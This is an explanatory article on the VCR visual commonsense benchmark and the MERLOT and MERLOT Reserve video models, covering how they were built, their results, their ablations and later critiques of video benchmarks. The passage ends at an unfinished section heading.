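# Yejin Choi's visual commonsense research: the VCR dataset and the MERLOT and MERLOT Reserve models

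## 2018 to 2019: VCR, a test of understanding a scene

Visual Commonsense Reasoning (VCR) is a multiple-choice test of whether a computer program can work out what is going on in a picture, including why people are acting as they are, what they want, and what will happen next. Four researchers at the University of Washington built it in 2018: Rowan Zellers, who was then a doctoral student; Yonatan Bisk; and Zellers's two advisers, Ali Farhadi and Yejin Choi. Choi, a computer scientist born in South Korea who works on language processing and computer vision, won a MacArthur Fellowship in 2022 and is now at Stanford. In 2021 and 2022, Zellers, Farhadi, Choi and other colleagues at the university and the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory in Seattle, built MERLOT and MERLOT Reserve, two models that learn from YouTube videos.

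By 2018, computer vision systems were good at outlining and labeling objects, such as the people, plates and cups in a photograph of a restaurant. In *From Recognition to Cognition*, Zellers, Bisk and colleagues (2019) called this recognition and distinguished it from cognition, meaning the ability to infer people's intentions and relations, and what happened before or after the moment shown. Their leading example is a film still of three people sitting at a table in a diner. A server, person3, has arrived with food, and one of the customers, person4, is pointing at another, person1. Most viewers grasp at once that person4 is telling the server that person1 ordered the pancakes, which object labels alone don't show.

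A viewer understands the picture partly by knowing how a restaurant meal goes. The AI researchers Schank and Abelson (1975), in *Scripts, Plans and Knowledge*, introduced the "script" to account for what people know about everyday situations like this. Schank, in *Using Knowledge to Understand*, wrote one out for a restaurant from the customer's side: go in and find a table, read the menu and order, eat, pay and leave. Each step makes the next one possible, so a program that has the script can infer from John ordering a hamburger that he had sat down. Bower et al. (1979), summarising the theory, wrote that a person knows hundreds of such routines, from riding a bus to visiting a dentist. The diner question depends on script knowledge, namely that food arrives after somebody has ordered it and that the person carrying it may not know who did.

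In *Grounding Language by Seeing, Hearing, and Interacting*, the doctoral dissertation that collects this work, Zellers (2022) treated VCR as one way to measure how well a system grounds language, or ties it to perception or experience of the world. Zellers conceded that grounding is hard even to define, and that a system can pass a benchmark while generalising little beyond it.

Google released the language model BERT in October 2018, while the VCR team was still collecting data. In a first stage, called pretraining, Google's researchers trained it on Wikipedia and a large set of books, largely by hiding words and having the model predict them. Anyone could then fine-tune it, which means training it further on examples of a single task. The VCR team used BERT to help select the test's wrong answers, as a baseline that never received the picture, and to supply the word representations for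 their own model.

### The task

Each VCR item includes a film still in which an object detector has outlined people and things and tagged each one, for example as person1 or cup2. Questions, answers and rationales use these tags instead of phrases like "the woman on the right", so a model doesn't have to work out who a sentence is about.

The question in the diner item is "Why is person4 pointing at person1?" The correct answer is that he is telling person3 that the pancakes are person1's order. The three wrong answers are that he has just told a joke, that he feels accusatory, and that he is giving person1 directions. The correct rationale is that person3 is bringing food to the table and might not know whose order is whose. The three wrong rationales are that the pancakes are already in front of person1, that person4 is taking everyone's order, and that person3 is looking at the pancakes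 while she and person2 smile a little. All four rationales concern food or ordering, so topic alone does not identify the correct one.

Models receive three scores on VCR. Q→A is the share of questions for which a model picks the right answer. QA→R is the share for which it picks the right rationale, given the question and the correct answer. Q→AR is the share for which it gets both right. Random guessing scores 25% on the first two and 6.25% on the combined score.

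The team wanted models to be right "for the right reasons", but the rationale stage is weaker evidence of that than it may seem. Zellers and colleagues trained each model separately for the two stages, and the rationale stage gives the model the correct answer regardless of which one it chose earlier. Getting both stages right therefore does not show that the model used the rationale to reach its answer. The rationales also reveal the answer to any system that reads them before answering, so the rules on the official leaderboard page, *Visual Commonsense Reasoning*, require a system to commit to an answer first. Entrants submit a rationale choice for every possible answer.

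### The data

The dataset holds 290,000 questions about 110,000 stills. The stills come from two collections of clips, the Large Scale Movie Description Challenge and the MovieClips channel on YouTube, and cover more than 2,000 films. An appendix to the preprint, *From Recognition to Cognition* (2018), describes how the team picked the stills. A program stepped through each clip at one frame a second, looked for cuts, and kept the middle frame of each shot. An object detector called Mask R-CNN tagged the objects in each frame, and the team dropped frames with fewer than two people or fewer than three confident tags.

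Many of the remaining frames were still dull, with two people doing nothing in particular. Zellers labelled 2,000 images by hand as interesting or not, then trained a simple classifier on the number of people and objects in each, which selected 72,000 images. The people writing the questions also rated each image as they worked, and the team later trained a neural network on those ratings to select 40,000 more.

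Those writers were workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Each worker received a still and captions describing the surrounding clip, and wrote one to three questions, each with an answer and a rationale. The captions let workers write about what happens next, but also gave them information about the scene that test takers don't get. The instructions discouraged questions such as what person1 is wearing. The team required an entry exam and paid 22 cents for each set of question, answer and rationale, which workers said came to between 8 and 25 dollars an hour. At first, some workers wrote elaborate stories only loosely connected to the picture. The team helped stop this by making workers rate how likely their own answers were.

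Answers average 7.5 words and rationales 16, and almost all are unique. The team divided the data by film into eleven parts, so that no film in the test set appears in training. Eight parts (212,923 questions) are for training, one (26,534) is for validation, and one (25,263) is for testing. The team held back the remaining part for a later blind evaluation.

By keyword count, 38% of the questions ask for an explanation ("Why is person11 wearing sunglasses inside?"), 24% concern an activity, and 13% concern time, such as what person6 will do after unpacking the groceries. Smaller shares concern mental states, roles, places and hypotheticals. The categories are rough, since a question about why somebody feels embarrassed concerns both an explanation and a mental state. The authors also warned that films are heavily biased against women and minorities, and advised against real-world use of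 models trained on VCR.

### Adversarial Matching

A test of this size needs about 1.7 million wrong options, three for every answer and three for every rationale. Earlier teams had paid people to write wrong options, which is expensive and leaves patterns that a model can use to guess the answer. Workers who had to contradict a sentence for SNLI, a language dataset, often wrote that "nobody" was doing what the sentence described, so the word alone predicted the label. In ROCStories, where a model picks the right ending for a short story, it can reach 75% accuracy using only the style of the endings.

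Machine-written options contain telltale patterns of their own. Earlier in 2018, Zellers, Choi and colleagues had built SWAG, a text-only test of predicting what happens next. A language model wrote the wrong endings, and other models filtered them. Humans scored 88% and the best models scored under 60%, but BERT then reached about 87%. Zellers attributed much of this result to BERT picking up stylistic differences between human and machine writing, which took little common sense.

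Adversarial Matching, the team's method for creating VCR's answer options, uses only sentences that people wrote as correct answers. Each sentence is the right option for one question and a wrong option for exactly three others, so an answer's wording alone gives almost no information about whether it is right.

The hard part is matching borrowed answers to questions. A borrowed answer has to suit the question well enough that a model can't dismiss it at once, but differ enough in meaning from the correct answer that it isn't also correct. Two language models estimate these properties. The relevance model, $P_{rel}$, is a version of BERT fine-tuned to tell a question's real answer from a random one. The similarity model, $P_{sim}$, is an older and faster system that estimates whether one sentence implies the other.

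Before scoring, a program rewrites the tags in each candidate so that they refer to people in the new picture. This sometimes produces nonsense such as person1 kissing person1, and the team relied on the relevance model to pass over such cases. The program also sorts answers by pronoun, because an option about "she" would be easy to rule out in a picture of two men. For question $i$ with correct response $r_i$, a response $r_j$ borrowed from question $j$ then gets the weight

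$$W_{i,j} = \log P_{rel}(q_i, r_j) + \lambda \log\bigl(1 - P_{sim}(r_i, r_j)\bigr)$$

where $\lambda$ sets how heavily similarity counts against a candidate.

Suppose the diner question has two candidates, with invented numbers. Candidate A, that person4 is letting the server know who gets the pancakes, has relevance 0.9 but similarity 0.99 to the correct answer. Candidate B, that person4 is giving directions, has relevance 0.6 and similarity 0.05.

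| | A | B | Preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| λ = 0.1 | −0.57 | −0.52 | B |
| λ = 0.01 | −0.15 | −0.51 | A |

At 0.1, the method picks B, which is a fair wrong option. At 0.01, it picks A as the wrong option even though A is correct, so a person who chose A would unfairly lose the point.

The actual procedure chooses wrong answers for a group of questions at once, using maximum-weight bipartite matching. This pairs each question with one borrowed answer so that the total weight over all pairs is as high as possible. A question may therefore miss its own best candidate if pairing that answer with another question gives a higher total. Three rounds produce three wrong options, and in later rounds the similarity term also covers options already assigned, which keeps the choices distinct.

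To choose $\lambda$, the team had workers solve 100 items at each of several values. It settled on 0.1 for answers and 0.01 for rationales, where people scored roughly 90%. The low value for rationales carries the risk shown in the example, but the human results suggest that it seldom did much harm.

### R2C and the first results

The team's model, Recognition to Cognition Networks (R2C), scores each of the four options separately and picks the highest-scoring one. It works in three steps.

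It begins by linking words to image regions. Every word has a vector from BERT and a set of visual features. A tag such as person4 takes its features from that person's outline, while ordinary words take theirs from the whole picture. An LSTM, a network that processes a sequence item by item, combines the word vectors with the visual features.

The next step relates the option to the question and to the rest of the scene. For each word $r_i$ in the option, the model computes a weight for each word $q_j$ in the question and takes the weighted average:

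$$\alpha_{i,j} = \mathrm{softmax}(r_i M q_j), \qquad \hat{q}_i = \sum_j \alpha_{i,j}\, q_j$$

Here $M$ is a learned matrix, and softmax turns raw scores into weights that sum to one. In the diner item, this step can connect "he" to person4. A similar calculation over the detected objects can bring in ones that the sentence does not tag.

In the last step, called reasoning, another LSTM processes the combined material, and the model reduces the LSTM's output to a single score. Training raises the score of the correct option relative to the other three.

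The test-set results, in per cent, were:

| | Q→A | QA→R | Q→AR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance | 25.0 | 25.0 | 6.2 |
| MLB, best visual question-answering model | 46.2 | 36.8 | 17.2 |
| BERT, text only | 53.9 | 64.5 | 35.0 |
| R2C | 65.1 | 67.3 | 44.0 |
| Humans | 91.0 | 93.0 | 85.0 |

The human scores come from a majority vote of five workers on 200 questions, with a different five for the rationales. A majority vote is usually more accurate than one person, and a sample of 200 leaves a margin of error of about five points either way on the human score of 85.0. That score is a reasonable but imprecise target, and no leaderboard entry matched it until July 2024.

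A text-only model beat every existing model that used the picture, partly because the visual question-answering models used GloVe, an older set of word vectors that gives a word the same representation in every sentence. When the team gave those models BERT's vectors, MLB's score rose from 17.0 to 40.6 on the validation set, against 43.1 for R2C. R2C's design therefore accounted for about 2.5 points of its lead over MLB, the next-best model, and most of the lead came from better language representations.

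The ablation results, also from the validation set, are consistent with this. Removing the reasoning module lowered R2C's score by less than a point, from 43.1 to 42.2. Removing visual features lowered it to 33.8, and replacing BERT with GloVe lowered it to 18.3.

### What the words alone give away

Zellers and colleagues tested this and found that Adversarial Matching had worked as intended. When they gave BERT only the four answers, without the question or picture, it scored 27.6% on Q→A, close to the 25% expected by chance. On four earlier video question-answering datasets with human-written wrong answers, the same test gave scores between 33.8% and 45.8%, where chance was 20%.

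Adding the question, still without the picture, raised BERT to 53.8% on answers and 64.1% on rationales. *From Recognition to Cognition* suggests that the rationale score is higher because the matching keeps the four rationales far apart in meaning, so some will justify the given answer better than others. Removing visual features from R2C lowered its accuracy by 10.7 points on answers but only 4.0 on rationales, although the rationales were supposed to show that a model had understood the scene.

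Some of the 53.8% reflects legitimate knowledge. Fire hydrants are usually red, and a person who heard the diner question without seeing the still might guess that somebody was sorting out an order. But the score doesn't distinguish a model that reads pictures better from one that better judges which sentence plausibly follows another. The same ambiguity applies to the scores of the pretrained models that climbed the leaderboard from 2019 on, including MERLOT. Other researchers later found further shortcuts in the wording of the answer options.

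## 2021: MERLOT learns from silent video frames and transcripts

By 2021, the best models on VCR had learned from still images paired with captions. A caption for the diner image might be "people sitting at a table eating". Zellers, Lu and colleagues (2021) argued in *MERLOT* that such captions are too literal to teach a model what viewers infer about events before and after the picture. Viewers can infer that the people met up and came into the restaurant before sitting down, and that the server will probably go back to the kitchen afterwards. Writing out all such facts by hand is impractical, and the team thought it far from obvious that even 400 million captioned images would teach a model to reason about time. They hypothesized that a model could acquire script knowledge from video, which shows what comes before and after each moment.

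MERLOT (Multimodal Event Representation Learning Over Time) is self-supervised, meaning its training signals come from the videos rather than human labels. It receives still frames and a transcript of the speech, but no sound.

### The videos

The team built its training set, YT-Temporal-180M, from 27 million candidate videos. These included how-to videos from the existing HowTo100M collection, vlogs of daily life, and videos from channels that YouTube lists under topics such as science. The team dropped videos that had no English transcript, ran over 20 minutes or showed video games. To avoid downloading all the rest, they checked four thumbnails from each. They kept a video only if a small image classifier found at least four kinds of everyday object in the thumbnails and the thumbnails differed from one another. This ruled out videos that showed only an album cover or a person talking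 to a camera, and left six million videos. The classifier was trained on COCO, an image collection labelled by people, so human labels influenced which videos went into the training set.

YouTube's automatic transcripts lack punctuation and contain many errors. The team fine-tuned a language model to repair them, using news articles that they had corrupted by removing punctuation, replacing words with similar-sounding ones and inserting "umm". They then cut each video into segments of 32 tokens (words or pieces of words) and kept one frame from the middle of each segment. This produced 180 million segments.

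About 30% of the selected videos were local news broadcasts. Zellers and colleagues warned that local news in the United States spends a lot of time on crime, sometimes in a racist and sensational way, and that a model could learn the same patterns. They cited research linking local news viewing to more explicit racialized beliefs about crime, and found several crime topics in their own analysis of the transcripts. They did not report measuring such bias in MERLOT. They kept the footage because it seemed to improve performance, and advised against deploying the model. VentureBeat, a technology news site, repeated the warning in its 2021 coverage of the preprint, but overstated the share of local news by describing the data as largely local news.

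### The model and its three objectives

MERLOT consists mainly of an image encoder, which turns each frame into a grid of vectors, and a joint encoder, which combines these vectors with the words. The joint encoder is a Transformer, a network that uses learned attention weights to determine how much each word or image patch draws on every other one. Earlier models relied on an object detector trained on human-drawn boxes. MERLOT's image encoder started from random values and needs about 2% of the detector's computation. The joint encoder started from RoBERTa, a model already trained on text.

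Consider an invented video in which a man mends a flat bicycle tire, with the segments shortened:

| Segment | Frame | Words |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A bicycle upside down in a kitchen | "okay so, um, I got a flat on the way home" |
| 2 | Hands levering the tire off the wheel | "you just, you know, work your way round until the tube comes out" |
| 3 | A tube under water in a sink, with bubbles | "and, yeah, there it is, that's the hole in the tube" |
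| 4 | Hands holding a pump against the tire | "so that should get me to work tomorrow" |

**Matching frames to words.** The first objective trains the model to match each frame with the words spoken around it. The words of segment 4 could accompany almost any picture, so a text-only encoder first processes the whole transcript and produces one vector per segment. Its vector for segment 4 can therefore reflect that the man is finishing a bicycle repair. With $v_i$ as the vector for frame $i$ and $t_j$ as the vector for segment $j$, both scaled to length one, the probability that frame $i$ belongs to segment $j$ is

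$$p(j \mid i) = \frac{\exp(v_i \cdot t_j / 0.05)}{\sum_k \exp(v_i \cdot t_k / 0.05)}$$

Training raises the probability of the true match and lowers the probabilities of the alternatives, which makes this a contrastive loss. Dividing by 0.05 magnifies differences in similarity, so a segment with similarity 0.6 gets about seven times the probability of one with 0.5. The alternatives include about 16,000 segments from the same training batch. Some come from the same video, so the model has to distinguish the frame of hands with a pump from the frame of hands with a tire lever.

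**Predicting hidden words.** The second objective hides about a fifth of the words and has the joint encoder predict them from the remaining words and the frames. BERT's developers hid words at random, but this works less well on speech. Hiding "um" or "you know" teaches the model nothing about the picture, and hiding one mention of "tube" teaches it little more, because it can copy the word from the other mention. The team therefore chose words at random only half the time, and otherwise chose from the 20% that received the most attention from the text-only encoder, which tended to be concrete words. If both mentions of "tube" are hidden, the frame of the sink is the best evidence for the missing word.

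**Ordering frames.** For the third objective, the team removed the position markers from some frames in 40% of cases. For each pair of frames, the model predicts which came first. If frames 2 and 4 have lost their markers, a model that has learned the steps of a repair can infer that the tire comes off before anyone pumps it up. But the words stay in the correct order, so a model can also match frame 2 to "work your way round" and get its position from the text. Success at this task therefore doesn't prove that a model has script knowledge.

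The team trained MERLOT on all three objectives together for 40 epochs, or passes through the data. This took 30 hours on a large cluster of Google's TPU chips.

### Results on VCR and video questions

For VCR, the team fine-tuned MERLOT on the test's training questions. Because the model has no object detector, they drew a colored outline around each tagged person or object on the still itself, always using the same color for person1. The strongest earlier model of the same size was ERNIE-ViL, which Yu, Tang and colleagues (2020), in *ERNIE-ViL*, had trained at Baidu on about 3.8 million captioned images. Larger versions of ERNIE-ViL and of VILLA, another model trained on captions, had already scored higher on the combined measure. The test-set results, in per cent, were:

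| | Q→A | QA→R | Q→AR |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERNIE-ViL, same size | 77.0 | 80.3 | 62.1 |
| MERLOT | 80.6 | 80.4 | 65.1 |
| VILLA, larger | 78.9 | 82.8 | 65.7 |
| ERNIE-ViL, larger | 79.2 | 83.5 | 66.3 |

MERLOT chose answers more accurately than even the larger models, but it beat the same-size ERNIE-ViL on rationales by only 0.1 points. Visual features had also helped R2C more with answers than with rationales, so MERLOT's gain may come mostly from processing the picture better.

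The team also fine-tuned MERLOT on 12 video question-answering benchmarks, using five to seven still frames per clip, and set a record on each.

| Benchmark | Task | Earlier best | MERLOT |
|---|---|---|---|
| TGIF-Action | Name the repeated action in a GIF | 82.8 | 94.0 |
| TGIF-FrameQA | Answer an open question about a GIF | 60.3 | 69.5 |
| TGIF-Transition | Say what came before or after a given state | 87.8 | 96.2 |
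| LSMDC-MC | Pick the right caption for a film clip | 73.5 | 81.7 |
| TVQA+ | Answer questions on TV clips, with objects outlined | 76.2 | 80.9 |
| LSMDC fill-in-the-blank | Supply a missing word in a description | 48.6 | 52.9 |
| MSR-VTT-MC | Pick the right caption for a short clip | 88.2 | 90.9 |
| TVQA | Answer questions on TV clips | 76.2 | 78.7 |
| ActivityNet-QA | Answer open questions on longer videos | 38.9 | 41.4 |
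| MSRVTT-QA | Answer open questions on short clips | 41.5 | 43.1 |
| VLEP | Pick the likelier next event, out of two | 67.5 | 68.4 |
| DramaQA | Answer questions on drama clips | 81.0 | 81.4 |

MERLOT's gains were uneven across the 12 benchmarks. It beat the previous best score by less than a point on VLEP, which tests predictions of what will happen next and is the benchmark closest to the team's hypothesis. On the ActivityNet-QA questions classed as temporal, it scored 4.0%, below an earlier model's 4.9%. Its overall gain on ActivityNet-QA came from other categories, such as motion and yes-or-no questions.

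### Putting picture stories in order

The most direct test of script knowledge used picture stories, each with five images and five captions. MERLOT received the captions in order and had to arrange the images to match. The test was zero-shot, so MERLOT had no training on the stories. For each caption and image, it estimated whether the image belonged before, with or after the caption, and the team chose the arrangement with the highest total log-probability.

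Across 5,000 stories, the rank correlation between MERLOT's order and the true order was 0.733, where 1 is a perfect match. CLIP, OpenAI's model trained on 400 million captioned images, reached 0.609, and UNITER, an earlier model trained on captions, reached 0.545. MERLOT put 84.5% of image pairs in the right order, compared with 78.7% for CLIP. The first version of the paper gave a pair score for MERLOT that was a few points too high because of an information leak, which the team corrected.

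In one story, a caption mentions "his kids", and the matching picture shows middle-aged adults. MERLOT placed the picture correctly, which seems to require knowing from the first caption that "he" is an old man. CLIP and UNITER couldn't use this clue because they scored each caption and image separately. The comparison shows the value of processing a whole story at once, but it can't isolate what MERLOT learned from events unfolding in video. The team had also prepared MERLOT for the format with ten more epochs on YouTube videos and a revised ordering objective, which they selected using a separate set of stories.

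### What the ablations support

The team retrained MERLOT with one component changed at a time, usually for only five epochs, and measured Q→A accuracy on VCR's validation set. The standard model scored 75.2% under these conditions.

| Change | Q→A |
|---|---|
| No matching of frames to words | 57.5 |
| No ordering of frames | 75.5 |
| One segment at a time in the joint encoder, words hidden at random | 73.8 |
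| Captioned images instead of video | 58.9 |
| Instructional videos only (HowTo100M) | 66.3 |
| Varied videos, same number as HowTo100M | 72.8 |
| Standard model trained for 40 epochs | 79.4 |

Matching frames to words was essential because the image encoder learned little without it. Ordering frames did not help on VCR and added only 0.2 points on TVQA+. Zellers and colleagues concluded that this ordering objective is useful mainly for querying the model about time, as in the story test, and that the model might learn the same information from the other two objectives.

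The single-segment result also fits the hypothesis poorly, because a joint encoder that never processed two frames together in pretraining came within 1.4 points of the standard model. Training for 40 epochs instead of five added 4.2 points, and scores were still rising at the end.

Video seems to beat captioned images by 16 points, but the researchers doubted this comparison. To keep the number of training steps equal, they passed through the much smaller caption collection about 300 times, and they suspected overfitting, in which a model memorises its training examples instead of learning general patterns. ERNIE-ViL's results also suggest that 58.9 is not the limit of what captions can teach. The same-size version scored 76.4 on the same validation questions after pretraining on captioned images, though it also used an object detector trained on human labels.

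Variety has better support. With the number of videos held equal, the varied set beat the instructional one by 6.5 points.

The team trained simple classifiers on each model's image features to name the activity in a clip from a single frame. Across 101 activities, accuracy was 87.1% with CLIP's features and 74.9% with MERLOT's. The team suggested that speech is a limited source for learning about activities because people in videos seldom state the obvious. A guitarist, for example, is unlikely to announce that he will now play a guitar while sitting in a chair, whereas a caption writer would mention the guitar.

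### Benchmarks that one frame can solve

VentureBeat reported that MERLOT had largely achieved its goal of following events over time. In 2022, two teams found that some of the benchmarks used to support such claims hardly test that ability.

Buch, Eyzaguirre and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting the "Video" in Video-Language Understanding*, built a model that can't use temporal information. It receives frames from a clip in shuffled order, picks one, and answers using only CLIP's representation of that frame. On MSR-VTT-MC, it scored 91.4% when choosing from four frames and 93.2% when choosing from sixteen, against MERLOT's 90.9%. Using a single frame without this selection gave 84.8%, so the model's success depended in large part on finding a clear, relevant frame.

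Lei, Berg and Bansal (2022), in *Revealing Single Frame Bias for Video-and-Language Learning*, trained a model on one random frame per video. At test time it received 12 frames, but no information about their order. It matched or beat MERLOT on three benchmarks after pretraining on 17 million images and videos, about a tenth as many examples as MERLOT's 180 million segments:

| | MERLOT | Single-frame training |
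|---|---|---|
| MSRVTT-QA | 43.1 | 43.5 |
| ActivityNet-QA | 41.4 | 43.1 |
| MSR-VTT-MC | 90.9 | 92.1 |

The same approach worked poorly when the task required recognizing motion. Lei and colleagues built a test in which a model has to find videos that match descriptions such as "Throwing [something] in the air and catching it", which name no object. A version of the single-frame model ranked a correct video first 42% of the time. Adding a component that processes four frames in order raised this to 77%.

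Together, the two studies cover three of MERLOT's 12 benchmarks. High scores on those three are not evidence of temporal understanding, because models with no information about order score equally well. The studies do not show whether MERLOT itself used the order of frames. The nine benchmarks they did not test include TGIF-Transition, whose questions are explicitly about before and after.

### Later tests of temporal order

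Newer benchmarks have often had the same weakness. In *TempCore*, Ok and Lee (2025) gave eight small open models either the most or the least relevant frames for each question. Across six widely used benchmarks, only 5.5% to 31% of questions depended on both visual input and the right frames. In *What Happens When*, Ahn, Choi and colleagues (2025) shuffled the frames on nine benchmarks, and two versions of the open model LLaVA-OneVision kept over 82% of their accuracy. The researchers suspected that the models infer a plausible course of events from isolated frames. That is a kind of script knowledge, but models can use it instead of checking what happened in the video.

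Models used to do poorly when asked directly for the order of images. In *Beyond Single Frames* (2025), even the best models struggled to exceed 30% at putting story images in order, and many scored only slightly above chance. Smaller models still make little use of frame order. *What Do Verifiable Rewards Teach Video-Language Models About Time?* (2026) compared accuracy on ordered and shuffled frames, and in 38 of 41 comparisons the difference was too small to distinguish from zero.

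The strongest models now do far better, at least when ordering two events. In *EvOrderBench*, Feng, Li and colleagues (2026) showed models a few frames from real videos and asked which of two actions came first. When the frames contained enough information to tell, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol was right 97.7% of the time and Google's Gemini 4 Argon 96.8%. The best open model reached 95.0%.

The test also includes cases where the frames don't give enough information to answer. In one, somebody turns on a lamp and opens a notebook between the first frame and the next. The correct response is "unclear", which GPT-6.1 Sol gave in 96.9% of such cases and the best open model in 83.3%. Ten of the twelve open models that answered without a reasoning step gave it less than half the time, even though the instructions told them to. MERLOT's ordering objective had no "unclear" option.

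## 2022: MERLOT Reserve adds sound

MERLOT learned from video frames and transcripts, but a transcript omits most of what a viewer hears. *MERLOT Reserve* (Zellers, Lu and colleagues, 2022) introduced a second model that also learns from the soundtrack. The paper introduces it with the example of someone cooking popcorn, where a transcript leaves out the kernels scattering into a metal pot, the first pops, and the pops slowing down when the popcorn is nearly done.

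The name refers to reentry, an idea about how children learn. When a child drops a spoon, they see it hit the floor and hear the clang at the same time. Developmental psychologists have hypothesized that such coincidences let each sense help train the others, so that a child comes to expect the clang from the sight alone without anyone explaining it. The team asked whether a model could learn in a similar way, by predicting the sound of a scene from its frames and words. To predict that the pops are slowing, for instance, a model has to infer from the picture how far along the popcorn is.

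### Twenty million videos

The team collected a new training set, YT-Temporal-1B, with 20 million videos and a billion frames. They started from the videos in MERLOT's collection, leaving out news and sports, and looked up YouTube's recommendations for each one. This led them to two million channels with 200 million videos.

To choose among these channels, the team paid Mechanical Turk workers to label 2,000 videos by whether the speech related to the picture and whether the video showed a variety of objects, actions and scenes. A language model fine-tuned on these labels then rated each channel from its video titles alone. The team dropped channels that seemed to have many slideshows, much irrelevant speech, or racist or sexist content, and took more videos from channels with varied actions. The language model estimated that 11% of the videos were news, a much smaller share than in MERLOT's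 data.

Repairing the automatic transcripts had improved MERLOT's VCR scores, but the team did not do it for MERLOT Reserve because running a language model over so much text would have taken too much computation.

### Matching hidden pieces

Reserve divides a video into segments of about five seconds. Each segment provides one frame from its middle and three audio clips of about 1.7 seconds each. The model receives each clip either as transcript text or as sound, never both.

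MERLOT Reserve first processes images, sound and text separately. Its image encoder does the same job as MERLOT's. A new sound encoder produces vectors from a spectrogram, which charts the strength of each pitch over time. A lookup table supplies a vector for each word or part of a word. A joint encoder then combines everything from eight segments, or about 40 seconds of video. The team trained all of these parts from random starting values, whereas MERLOT's joint encoder had started from RoBERTa. The base version took five days to train on a cluster of Google's TPU chips, and the large version, with 644 million parameters, took 16 days.

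The main training method is called contrastive span training. The team hides a quarter of the text and sound pieces, and for each gap the joint encoder produces a vector representing what should be there. Another encoder turns the true piece into a vector without access to the rest of the video. Training makes the two vectors similar, and makes the gap's vector less similar to those of other pieces in the batch. With $\hat{w}$ as the vector for the gap, $w$ as the vector for the true piece, and $W$ as the set of all candidates, the loss for one gap is

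$$\ell = -\log \frac{\exp(\sigma\, \hat{w} \cdot w)}{\sum_{w' \in W} \exp(\sigma\, \hat{w} \cdot w')}$$

The fraction is the probability the model gives to the true piece. The scale $\sigma$ magnifies differences in similarity, as dividing by 0.05 did in MERLOT, but MERLOT Reserve learns the value of $\sigma$ during training.

Suppose the team hides "that's the hole in the tube" in the bicycle video, and there are only three candidates. With invented numbers and a scale of 10, the calculation is:

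| Candidate | Similarity | exp(10 × similarity) | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| "that's the hole in the tube" (true) | 0.8 | 2,981 | 0.992 |
| "work your way round" | 0.3 | 20 | 0.007 |
| "preheat the oven" | 0.1 | 3 | 0.001 |

The loss is −log 0.992, or about 0.01, so this gap would hardly change the model. If "work your way round" had a similarity of 0.7, the probability of the true piece would fall to 0.73 and the loss would rise to 0.31. The model therefore learns mostly from candidates that it nearly confuses with the right one. In practice, each batch contains 49,152 text candidates and as many sound candidates, including pieces from the same video.

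Because the model matched whole phrases, the team no longer needed to favor concrete words when choosing what to hide, as they had for MERLOT. They calculated the loss in both directions, so the model also had to match each true piece to its gap, and used the same formula for sound. They kept MERLOT's task of matching frames to the transcript as a third objective, but dropped the task of putting frames in order.

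### Keeping the model from cheating

Early on, the team found that a model trained to predict sound from other sound reached a low loss but learned poor representations. They suspected that it relied on features unrelated to the events in the video. For example, every microphone alters a recording slightly, so a model given the audio from one part of a video could identify the missing audio by matching the microphone. It could also match the speaker's voice.

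They solved this by using two masked copies of each video. In one copy, the model receives frames and text, and predicts the hidden text and sound. In the other, it receives frames with a mixture of text and sound, but predicts only the hidden text. The model therefore never has sound as input when it predicts sound, and a microphone's hiss doesn't help it choose among pieces of text.

YouTube's captions created another shortcut because their timing is slightly off. If a piece of sound ends with somebody saying "pasta", but the captions assign the word to the next piece, which is hidden, the model could fill the gap by recognizing the spoken word, without learning anything about cooking. The team trained a small network to correct the timings. When sound was among the inputs, they also usually supplied the pieces next to a gap as text, so that there was no neighboring audio that might contain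 the hidden word.

### How much sound helps on silent stills

VCR questions come with a still image and no sound, so any benefit from sound has to come from what the model learned in pretraining. The team tested this by pretraining the base model for one epoch in several ways, then fine-tuning each version on VCR. Accuracy on the validation set, in per cent, was:

| Pretraining | Q→A |
|---|---|
| Hidden words, predicted independently | 67.2 |
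| Hidden words, predicted from left to right | 67.8 |
| Contrastive spans, with frames and text | 69.7 |
| Sound added as something to predict | 70.4 |
| Sound added as an input as well | 70.7 |
| Written web text added | 71.9 |

Sound added one point in total. The margin of error on each score is about half a point either way, so the gain is probably not just luck in the choice of questions. But the team reported only one result per setup, so it is unknown how much scores vary between training runs. Contrastive spans added 2.5 points and web text 1.2, both more than sound. Nine more epochs of pretraining raised the base model's accuracy by about five points. The team reported no full-length run without sound, so it is unclear whether the one-point gain holds with longer pretraining.

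Zellers and colleagues also examined the model's predictions for individual videos. In the popcorn video, the base model had to pick the hidden sound of the pops slowing down from about 48,000 candidates, including sounds from other stages of the same popping. By the end of pretraining, it gave the correct sound a probability of 60%. In another video, the hidden text was only the word "why", and the hidden sound was a woman laughing in astonishment at what a child wanted. The model learned to match this sound almost perfectly. These examples show that sound can carry information about physical changes and emotions that a transcript lacks. However, the team suggested that some matches in a set of randomly chosen videos may have been easier because of an Australian accent or a lecture setting, which have little to do with common sense.

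### The VCR record

The final models trained for ten epochs. Their test results on VCR, in per cent, were:

| | Q→A | QA→R | Q→AR |
|---|---|---|---|
| MERLOT | 80.6 | 80.4 | 65.1 |
| ERNIE-ViL, larger | 79.2 | 83.5 | 66.3 |
| Reserve, base | 79.3 | 78.7 | 62.6 |
| Reserve, large | 84.0 | 84.9 | 72.0 |
| VLUA | 82.3 | 87.0 | 72.0 |

In the paper, Zellers and colleagues claimed a new record, more than five points above earlier work. This holds for the published single models they compared, of which ERNIE-ViL was the best. But the *Visual Commonsense Reasoning* leaderboard lists a higher score from an earlier single model, VLUA, by the Chinese video company Kuaishou. VLUA scored 72.0 on the combined measure in June 2021, four months before the large Reserve's entry at 71.5, a figure also used in the paper's comparison of computing requirements. A Tencent model had reached 70.8 in November 2020.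 The leaderboard links no paper for VLUA or the Tencent model. On the project page, Zellers and colleagues made the more modest claim that Reserve had the best results "for its size".

Reserve had the highest answer score on the leaderboard when the team submitted it, but like MERLOT it did less well on rationales, where VLUA scored 2.1 points higher.

The base version scored 2.5 points below MERLOT on the combined measure, although it had learned from sound and from more than five times as many frames. It has slightly fewer parameters than MERLOT and needs about half the computation per answer option, partly because it processes smaller images. The large version needs about as much computation as MERLOT and a fifth as much as UNITER's large version, which relies on an object detector. Its lead over MERLOT combines the effects of a larger network, more data, a new objective and sound. Only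 the one-epoch tests separate any of these effects.

### Results on video

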